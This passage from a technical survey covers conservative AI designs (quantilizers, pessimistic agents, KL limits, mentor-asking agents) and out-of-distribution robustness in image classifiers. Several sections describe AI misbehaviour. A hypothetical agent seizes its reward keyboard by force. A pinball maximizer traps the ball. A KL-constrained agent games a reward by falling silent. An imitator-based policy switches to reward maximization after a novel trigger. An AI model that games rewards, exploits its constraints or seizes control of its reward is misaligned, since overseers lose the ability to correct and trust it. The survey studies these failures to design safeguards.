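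Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before. So if an action has some hidden harm, the expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/*q*, however wrong the estimates of value are. If people would cause some disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would cause it at most once in ten thousand. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher estimated value on average. This is because the limit prevents any action from becoming more than 1/*q* times as likely, so the best strategy is to make the top-ranked actions as likely as the limit allows.

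*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely good even if nobody has inspected it, whereas a maximizer might pick the rotten one.

In the earlier example, with 990 ordinary options worth $10 each and ten badly estimated strange ones worth −$20, the risk grows as the selection gets stricter.

| How the planner chooses | Chance of a strange option | Average true value |
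|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | $9.70 |
| At random from the top 10% | about 4% | about $8.90 |
| At random from the top 1% | about 36% | about −$0.90 |
| Highest estimate | about 99% | about −$19.60 |

(All the ordinary options here are worth the same, so selection has nothing to gain. In a real problem the top 10% would also contain better ordinary plans.)

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a similar bound for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. The agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least some threshold. If one state in 10,000 has a corrupted reward and good states are common enough, the best threshold is 0.99, and the agent loses at most about 2% of the possible reward. If one state in 100 is corrupted, it could lose 19%. Random choice helps because corrupted rewards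 tend to be in the states that a maximizer would seek out, and it would not help if they were scattered at random.

The quantilizer's bound depends on how safe its reference policy is. If people cause a disaster once in a hundred choices, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause it every time without violating the bound. The bound also weakens over repeated choices. Suppose a market crashes only if the system makes a certain trade five days in a row, and people make that trade on 1% of days, independently. People would cause the crash about once in ten billion five-day periods, but a quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with *q* = 0.01 could make the trade every day. Quantilizing once over whole five-day plans would keep the risk to at most one in a hundred million, but the same hundredfold selection would then have to improve all five days together.

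Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires the proxy to err mainly by overestimating the value of actions. Suppose half of people's actions carry a hidden harm of 100 and the other half a hidden benefit of 100. These cancel out on average, so the reference policy looks safe. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only from that half and does 100 of harm every time. When hidden benefits can be large, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

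Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them on the best-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a pinball game, a maximizer could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better on one task and somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball. The theorem applied only to pinball, so the experiments neither support nor undermine it very much.

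### Planning for the worst plausible world

The quantilizer uses the planner's estimates unchanged but limits how strongly the planner can optimize for them. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter instead designed an agent that uses pessimistic estimates. Cohen summarized the design in the post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

The agent considers many world-models that predict the observations and rewards its actions will produce, and it gives each model a probability based on that model's record so far. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. It then scores each plan by the *lowest* value any of the selected models gives it.

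| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of unusual plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 | 10 |
| B | 30% | 6 | 9 |
| C | 8% | 5 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The unusual plan has the higher average value, 8.7 compared with 5.8 for the familiar plan. But models A, B and C are all needed to cover the required 95%, and under the worst of these three, the familiar plan is worth 5 and the unusual plan 0, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. If the required share were 90%, models A and B would be enough, and the agent would choose the unusual plan.

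Cohen gives the example of an advanced agent in Oxford with two theories of where its reward comes from. Either the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the keyboard theory might seize the keyboard, by force if necessary. A pessimistic agent that still finds the other theory plausible expects that seizing the keyboard would upset the operators, so it does ordinary work that would earn reward under either theory.

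The agent can also hand any decision to a human mentor, and does so when the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's own pessimistic estimate. Assuming only that one of the agent's models describes the world correctly, Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If an event is simple enough to describe, and the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability the agent will never take an action that immediately causes it. If the event does happen, the mentor will have caused it first. The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognize the disaster they fear, not a definition of it.

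Cohen acknowledged that nobody could run the agent, because it requires an impossible amount of computation. He also acknowledged that a level of pessimism high enough to be safe might stop the agent from ever getting much better than its mentor. One reader observed that such a conservative agent "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance", which would matter in an emergency where the only good response is a new one.

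### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers of language models use a softer restraint, a penalty or limit on how far the trained policy moves from a reference policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy β, this is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions *a*. It is zero if the two policies are identical. A policy that always takes an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has the same divergence.

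But a limit of 4.6 nats is much weaker than the quantilizer's limit. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make a few actions much more likely if it stays close to the reference policy the rest of the time. A harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy could reach about 38% under the KL limit, while the quantilizer's limit caps it at one in ten thousand.

A limit on KL divergence gives absolute protection only against actions the reference policy never takes, because any policy that might take one has infinite divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that some other measures lack even this property. Total variation distance, for instance, measures how much probability has moved, so a limit on it still lets the agent shift a little probability to whatever maximizes its flawed objective, even if a perfectly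 trusted person would never do that.

The absolute protection disappears when the reference policy is a learned imitation of trusted people. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it hasn't seen enough of their behavior to rule the action out. The imitator is still an excellent copy by the usual measure. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly has infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

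Cohen and colleagues proved that this can go badly wrong. Their imitator considers every computable model of how people behave and favours models with short programs. We can alter any good model by adding an instruction to start maximizing reward when a certain new event happens. The altered model has made the same predictions so far, so past data can't favour the original over it. If the instruction is *b* bits long, the imitator gives the altered model at least 2^(−*b*) times the weight of the original.

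An agent can exploit this by waiting for the new thing to happen and then acting as the altered model would. The switch incurs a total penalty of at most about 0.69*b* nats, however long the agent goes on acting that way. For an instruction of 1,000 bits, the penalty is under 700 nats, or less than a thousandth of a nat per action over a million actions.

More data from people hardly helps. It rules out some triggers because they are no longer new, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

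They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. When the agent could diverge from that policy by only 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once a conversation contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more.

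With 10 nats the agent did this only some of the time. Even so, a second language model acting as judge preferred conversations from the original Mixtral about 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers fall silent even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the reference policy that imitates them.

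The experiment does not confirm the theorem. Silence added little divergence because language models continue patterns, and the agent did not need to wait for anything new to happen. The theorem also assumes an ideal imitator that no real network matches, and a real network may give strange alternatives much less weight, or much more. Both results still support advising developers to watch the total divergence over a whole conversation, since a small divergence per word can add up to a complete change of behaviour.

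Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ingredients | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
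| Borrow them from a neighbour | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Synthesize them | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 20% |

If a correct model of the person is among the models kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same KL divergence of the person. The agent asks for help less often over time, though perhaps not quickly. The theorem guarantees that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, which would allow a probability of nearly 1% after a million steps. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to endorse it where the stakes are catastrophic, because the group might miss an important possibility.

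### The case for asking a mentor

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, centres his research on AI systems that ask for help. He reasons that developers rarely deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so when a deployed system starts to behave badly, the likely cause is something that differs from training. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that sufficiently general systems will meet new situations however carefully they are trained.

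Better generalization cannot fully solve this. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on counters that never had a vase on them. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking a vase is good, bad or unimportant. Constant human supervision isn't practical for millions of systems, and people may react too slowly. Plaut concludes that the system should notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. He and others have also tried this approach in video games.

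Plaut accepts the objection that a system with bad goals would hide its uncertainty. He intends the approach as part of training a system to have good goals, not as a way to catch one that already has bad ones.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell drop the assumption, made in most theories of learning, that a system can try everything and recover from its mistakes. At each step their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he or she would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, calculated as the product of the chances for each action. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

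They first prove that the task can be hopeless. Suppose that situations are points between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other has a tiny risk, averaging 0.0025%. The safe action varies from section to section with no pattern. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, compared with 100% for the mentor. In general, if an agent asks questions on a smaller and smaller share of its steps, its regret can approach the maximum of 1.

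Their positive theorem rules out such cases with two assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that if the mentor took some action in a similar situation, taking it now is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. The difference is at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, for some constant *L*.

The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. A family is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best learner. This requirement excludes even rules of the form "yes above some cut-off between 0 and 1". Their VC dimension is only 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep asking about points ever closer to the cut-off. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the situations contain some randomness,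 which prevents an adversary from choosing them too precisely.

The agent mostly follows a standard learning method, which it updates by asking the mentor at random moments. It also asks whenever its situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. The standard method keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one. Together they make both the total regret and the rate of asking go to zero as the number of steps grows.

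The rates depend on *n*, the number of measurements that describe a situation. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the formulas give these values after a million steps.

| Measurements | Share of steps with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |

An agent might do much better than these bounds, but they guarantee little for a system that takes camera images as input. The regret bound is also proportional to *L*, which has to be enormous if a burrito with a trace of toxin counts as very close to a safe one. As with narrow concepts, the guarantee is useful only if dangerous differences are large in the description the agent uses.

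In a later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where one action can permanently close off others. They illustrate the difficulty with two unmarked doors, one leading to heaven and one to hell. An agent that can learn only by opening doors can only guess. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the average reward of an agent with a mentor approaches the mentor's, while its requests for help again become rare.

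Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are also very slow when a situation is described by many measurements, and that the agent must measure distances between situations perfectly. They liken this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Their agent begins with no knowledge, so giving it some of the mentor's past decisions at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions it asks.

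### When there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent without a mentor. At each step, it can follow a policy it already has or do nothing. Doing nothing always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one completely familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

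Under these assumptions, an agent that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Caution alone cannot help an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there. It must either take the risk or give up any reward it might have earned.

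Liaw and Plaut's agent draws a boundary around the familiar situation and does nothing outside it. It divides the space inside into small cells and follows its policy in each one until the results show that the policy does harm there. The boundary's distance increases slowly with the number of planned steps, from about 14 for a million steps to about 21 for a billion. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per step, compared with always making the better choice, goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

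With two measurements and all the constants set to 1, the bound takes about 10²⁰ steps to become better than the guarantee for an agent that never does anything. The agent also does some harm on purpose, since it learns which cells are bad by acting in them. The theorem allows this harm because it is small compared with what the agent can gain over a long enough run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model a long enough run can make up for any mistake, however large, which is not true of a death.

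The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That may be true for a program that recommends treatments, if a doctor is there to take over. But a car on a motorway or a robot halfway through an operation can't simply stop, so its designers would have to give it another fallback that is safe in situations they did not foresee.

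## Tests of classifiers on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

The guarantees for systems that abstain or ask for help assume that the system can detect when an input is unfamiliar. Much of the experimental evidence on whether trained networks can do this comes from image classifiers. Researchers train a network on one set of pictures, test it on another, and record how often it is right and whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

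### New photographs of the same things

Even a careful attempt to avoid a distribution shift can produce one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the steps used to make the originals. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from the same period and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They collected 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every classifier was less accurate on the new pictures, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

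Chance could explain only about one point of this. A more worrying possibility was that years of tuning against the same test pictures had fitted the models to those pictures in particular. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less than older ones. On ImageNet, the results fell close to a line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

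with both accuracies in per cent. A model that was one point better on the old pictures was therefore about 1.1 points better on the new ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidates, the models' accuracies returned almost exactly to their old levels. So an unintended difference in how people selected photographs had lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

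Larger shifts reduce accuracy more. Most photographs of chairs show them upright, from the front, in a room. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed these regularities by having people photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and camera positions. The collection has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared kinds, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40–45% lower than on ImageNet.

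Some of that loss came from clutter. When Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, gave the models only the object instead of the whole scene, they recovered about 10–15% of the loss. He also found that many of the pictures are hard for people, and that these tend to be the ones models misclassify.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

A computer-generated scene lets researchers change an object's pose and nothing else. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects found on or near roads, such as a school bus and a traffic light. Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet, recognized 83% of ordinary views. When the researchers placed each object at random positions and angles, the network was right about 3% of the time for the median object.

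That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation, because many random positions were far from the camera, where the object looked small, and the correct answers were concentrated among the nearer ones. But even a rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The network tended to be less confident when it was wrong (median confidence 0.21) than when it was right (0.41). Yet across the 30 objects, it also gave 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7. Adding misclassified poses to the training data did not make networks reliable on other objects of the same kinds, such as a different school bus.

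Some later models did much better. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and models 147 images of upright and rotated objects and asked them to choose between two labels. With rotated objects, people were right 98.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The best of five image-only networks scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was somewhat unfair to networks, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones another network had got wrong. On the rest, the best image-only network scored 82%. The GPT-4 and Claude models of the time also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, so adding language to a vision model was not enough by itself.

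When an image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the image-only networks.

### Hospitals, wheat fields and codebases

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, unlike the artificial problem of chairs photographed at random angles. Five of the datasets are shown here.

| Task | What changes | Familiar data | Shifted data |
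|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Place and time | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | Year and region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing program code | Codebase | 75.4% | 67.9% |

For the comments, the first figure is the overall average and the second is for the group on which the model did worst. The training data included all the groups, so this shift stays within its support.

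A model may score lower in a new place because the task is harder there, not because the place is unfamiliar. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to pick out. To check for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model for four of the datasets, including wheat and land use, on a mixture that included data from the new places. They then tested both models on those places. The "familiar" figures for wheat and land use come from the second model. It did clearly better, so the task was learnable and the first model had lacked suitable examples.

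Three training methods designed to find patterns that hold across different sources scored between 59.5% and 68.4% on the tumour slides, below the 70.3% of ordinary training. The main exception was the toxic comments, where the best of the three raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%.

The benchmark can't show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which models did substantially worse after the shift. They list several others that they left out because the loss was small, including datasets for recognizing objects in images taken from cars in new locations and for judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews written by new users.

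### Better extrapolation or wider training data?

By 2025, models trained on very large collections of web images had recovered most of the accuracy that earlier models lost on the older image benchmarks. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model that was trained on 5.4 billion pairs of images and captions and classifies a picture by matching it to a written label. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from images alone and then needs only a simple classifier added to it.

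| Test | Best model in 2019 study | *Perception Encoder* | *DINOv3* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.9% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 72.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| ObjectNet | | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| Sketches | | 76.5% | 71.3% |

(The two models' scores are not directly comparable because the testing procedures differ. *Perception Encoder*'s ObjectNet score covers the kinds that ImageNet shares, and it falls to 79.0% on all 313.)

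These gains are larger than progress on ordinary pictures would predict. If the line fitted in 2019 still held, *Perception Encoder* would score about 74.6% on the re-collected ImageNet and *DINOv3* about 77.9%. Both score several points higher, although their ImageNet scores are slightly beyond the range used to fit the line. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet and 12.6 points on ObjectNet.

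Better extrapolation could produce this pattern, but so could training data that already contain the "shifted" cases. Billions of web images surely include overturned chairs and pencil drawings of dogs. An overturned chair is within the training distribution of a model trained on those images, even though researchers still call the test out-of-distribution.

Several results support the second explanation. In the wheat and satellite tests, adding examples from the new places raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points without changing the kind of network. Training *Perception Encoder* on 22 million videos, which tend to show objects from changing angles, raised its ObjectNet score by about a point but its ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. When the extra training data covered only 30 objects in odd poses, networks did not extend what they learned to other objects. These results don't rule out some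 real improvement in extrapolation, since newer models are often larger as well as trained on more data.

Barbu and colleagues warned that exact copies of test pictures could end up in collections gathered from the web, as had already happened with ImageNet and a popular set of bird photographs. They put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet picture so that anyone could search for copies.

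Why a model recognizes an overturned chair matters little to most users, but it matters more for a planner, because a planner may create options that no one has photographed.

### Drifting towards the best constant answer

Accuracy on a shifted test does not show how a network fails. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to approach the single answer that would have worked best in training if the network had given it for every input.

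The best constant answer depends on the task. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number, it is the average of the training answers. If the network also predicts its own margin of error, the best constant answer includes a wide margin.

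They tested this on eight datasets:

- CIFAR-10 photographs, with digital corruptions added
- ImageNet photographs, replaced by sketches and artistic renditions
- product photographs of office and household objects, replaced by clip art and other styles
- two sets of pictures, one of living things and one of objects, in which the test used new subtypes of each class
- images of skin lesions, from patients in other countries
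- photographs of faces labelled by age, with blurring
- Amazon reviews, by new users

They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs, using features from an existing network. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average probability this classifier assigns to test inputs being from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable.

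Across the datasets, the networks' outputs were closer to the best constant on test sets with higher scores. The pattern held for convolutional networks, for a small transformer that read the reviews, and for three training objectives. Networks that predicted their own margin of error predicted wider margins on less familiar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking to zero.

The OOD score can be high even for an easy test set, such as one containing only the striped cats from a collection of cats. The distance from the constant is informative only when the test sets have similar mixes of correct answers. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so that choice alone may have produced some of the drift.

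### Shrinking features

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how training fits each layer's weights to the few directions in which the features of training examples vary. An unfamiliar input's features lie partly in other directions, so multiplying by the weights loses more of them. If each of five layers passed on half as much as it would for a familiar input, about 3% as much would remain at the end. The output then comes almost entirely from the biases, which are constants that the layers add to every input's features.

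Measurements on networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 supported both steps. The more the researchers rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the smaller the features became in the later layers. They also calculated the network's output with all the features at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the best constant. They found similar trends in a larger ImageNet network and in networks with and without normalization layers.

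*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) studies a formula that is consistent with this account. The formula expresses a trained network's output as its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples. An example has a large weight if changing the network's parameters would affect its output and the new input's output in similar ways. Two images can therefore be far apart in pixels but close by this measure, or the reverse. Inputs that share nothing with the training examples except the network's biases would all have nearly the same sum added to their original outputs.

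Outputs do not always drift towards the constant. Kang and colleagues made adversarial versions of handwritten digits by changing the pixels in the direction that most increased the network's error. These images had a higher OOD score, but their features were larger than normal and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimates people's ages moved its estimate towards the average when a face was blurred, but gave a higher estimate when impulse noise speckled the picture. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

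### When the fallback is to abstain

If a network tends to return to a constant answer, its designers can try to make that answer a safe one. Kang and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier that earns +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

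A network was trained to predict the reward for each of eleven options, the ten classes and abstaining, and the system picked the option with the highest prediction. For a clear picture of a car, the network should predict about +1 for "car", −4 for every other class and 0 for abstaining. As noise covers the picture, the predictions for the ten classes drift towards −3.5 while the prediction for abstaining stays at 0, so the system begins to abstain without a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

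An ordinary classifier, trained to name the correct class, keeps guessing on unfamiliar inputs because abstaining is never the correct label in its training data. On four datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward-predicting system increasingly outperformed the classifier as the shift grew. It came fairly close to an ideal policy that the researchers had tuned using the shifted test data.

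This caution depends on the rewards and on the mix of training examples. With ten equal classes, the fallback is to guess if the penalty for a mistake is less than one-ninth of a point, because guessing then has a positive average reward. An uneven mix can also make guessing the fallback, even with the original penalty. If 95% of the training pictures were of cats, always answering "cat" would earn 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75 on average. A network that reverted to its best constant answer would then label any sufficiently unfamiliar picture a cat.

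### Why confidence can both fall and grow

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the theorem of Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% far from the data, because the two results concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues consider an input multiplied by ever larger numbers, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly study pictures whose content changes while their pixels stay within the normal range. The supporting theorem of Kang and colleagues also assumes that inputs have a length of at most 1.

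A very small network can behave in both ways. Suppose its input is two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the gap between its scores for two classes is 0.5*x*₁. In the training data, *x*₁ is near 10 or −10 and *x*₂ is near 0.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), familiar | 5 | 99.3% |
| (1, 10), about as long but in a new direction | 0.5 | 62% |
| (20, 200), the same direction but 20 times as long | 10 | 99.995% |

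Turning the input vector in a new direction lowers the confidence because the weights filter out most of it. Increasing the vector's length then raises the confidence again. The two studies also use partly different networks. Several of the networks whose outputs drift towards a constant contain normalization layers, which limit the effect of length.

Some conflict remains, because ordinary networks were also very confident about the noise images that Hein and colleagues scaled up and then cut back to the valid range of brightness. Those images would contain many pixels at minimum or maximum brightness, as pictures with impulse noise do. Features may grow instead of shrinking on unfamiliar inputs of this type, but the two sets of experiments are too different to settle the question.

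### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a classifier is usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs, a system can flag any input on which the classifier's confidence is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this in 2016 as a simple baseline, measuring confidence by the softmax probability of the predicted class. Many more elaborate detectors followed, but according to Li and colleagues, the baseline is still competitive with them.

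The baseline is still a weak detector in absolute terms. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data, and set each threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. With the baseline and three similar methods, more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures also passed on average. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs were unfamiliar, a detector performing at this level would flag about 50 familiar inputs and only 4 of the 10 unfamiliar ones.

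This is compatible with the drift towards a constant, because average confidence can fall while many unfamiliar pictures still score as high as ordinary familiar ones.

Researchers divide new kinds of input into near cases, which resemble the familiar classes, and far cases, which do not. Near cases are usually harder to detect. To find out how hard, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, an advantage that no real detector has. They measured how often a method rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, this classifier ranked the two wrongly more than 5% of the time on pictures of new kinds of object chosen to be a difficult test for ImageNet. The real detectors did worse. Larger models and more training data improved results only slowly.

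Some pictures that look very different from the training data are also hard to detect as unfamiliar. The confidence-based methods did about as well as chance on close-ups of striped textures, even though ImageNet classes are mostly objects and animals.

Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier's confidence reflects how strongly it favors one familiar label over the others, rather than whether the input came from the familiar source. An ordinary photograph of a dog on a sofa may have two correct labels, so a good classifier should split its confidence between them. Confidence-based methods scored only about 0.6 on the measure just described, where guessing scores 0.5, when separating ImageNet pictures with several correct labels from pictures of new kinds.

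The criticism applies less to a system that only needs to avoid mistakes. If a classifier trained on clear photographs correctly identifies a blurred one, rejecting that picture as unfamiliar would gain nothing. Li and colleagues themselves distinguish detecting a change from coping with it. But a system with a narrow concept has to reject new kinds of thing, and its confidence about the old kinds is poor evidence that it will.

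One remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

### Training for low confidence

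A related approach keeps the original classes but trains the network to be unsure about other inputs. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch noise. They shuffled the pixels of real pictures or chose pixel values at random, then blurred the result. The network had to classify the real pictures correctly and give every class equal probability on the noise.

The first method lowered the network's confidence on the noise images themselves, but small changes to a noise image could still make the network very confident. The second method searched around each noise image, changing each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, to find the point where the network was most confident, and trained it to give low confidence there. This greatly reduced confidence near noise and lowered it on unrelated sets of real pictures, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

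Noise is easy to make, but real unfamiliar inputs rarely look like it. Other researchers have instead used real pictures from outside the familiar classes, a method called outlier exposure. Li and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection for most sets of new objects, but not for handwritten digits, which are very unlike the pictures used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of familiar objects in shifted conditions, because the training had made the network assign low confidence to a wide range of inputs, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly.

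### Inputs chosen by a search

All these benchmarks use inputs collected with little or no regard to the score the tested network would give them, whereas a planner's inputs depend on that score. A classifier that made no mistakes on 50,000 random test pictures could still have an error rate as high as 0.006% (with 95% confidence). At that rate, a search through ten million options from the same source would include about 600 mistakes, and the planner would favour any that received high scores.

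Random tests and searches have already given different results on the same networks, both near the noise images and with the adversarial digits.

A network whose predictions drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs may still give a planner some protection. Suppose the network predicts the value of plans, the average value in training was 2, and the best familiar plan has a predicted value of 8. Most strange plans would get predictions near 2, so the planner would choose the familiar one. But it would prefer a strange plan if every familiar plan available had a predicted value of only 1. And if one strange plan in a million produced unusually large features and a predicted value of 20, a thorough search would select it.

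A planner restricted to inputs that pass a detector will choose the highest-scoring one that passes. The average share of strange inputs that the detector catches is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch the one the planner prefers. Even a detector that stopped 99% of strange plans, far better than those in Li and colleagues' tests, would let through about 100 out of 10,000.

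## Experiments with planners and design searches trained on fixed data

Researchers have studied the effects of search directly in two settings where a system learns to predict scores from a fixed set of records, then searches for whatever it predicts will score best. In the first, the system has to work out a good policy from records of an agent's past actions, and in the second it has to improve on recorded designs, such as proteins and robot bodies. The system can't test policies or designs while it learns, but researchers can run the results in a simulator and compare the actual scores with the predicted ones.

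### How Q-learning spreads a mistake

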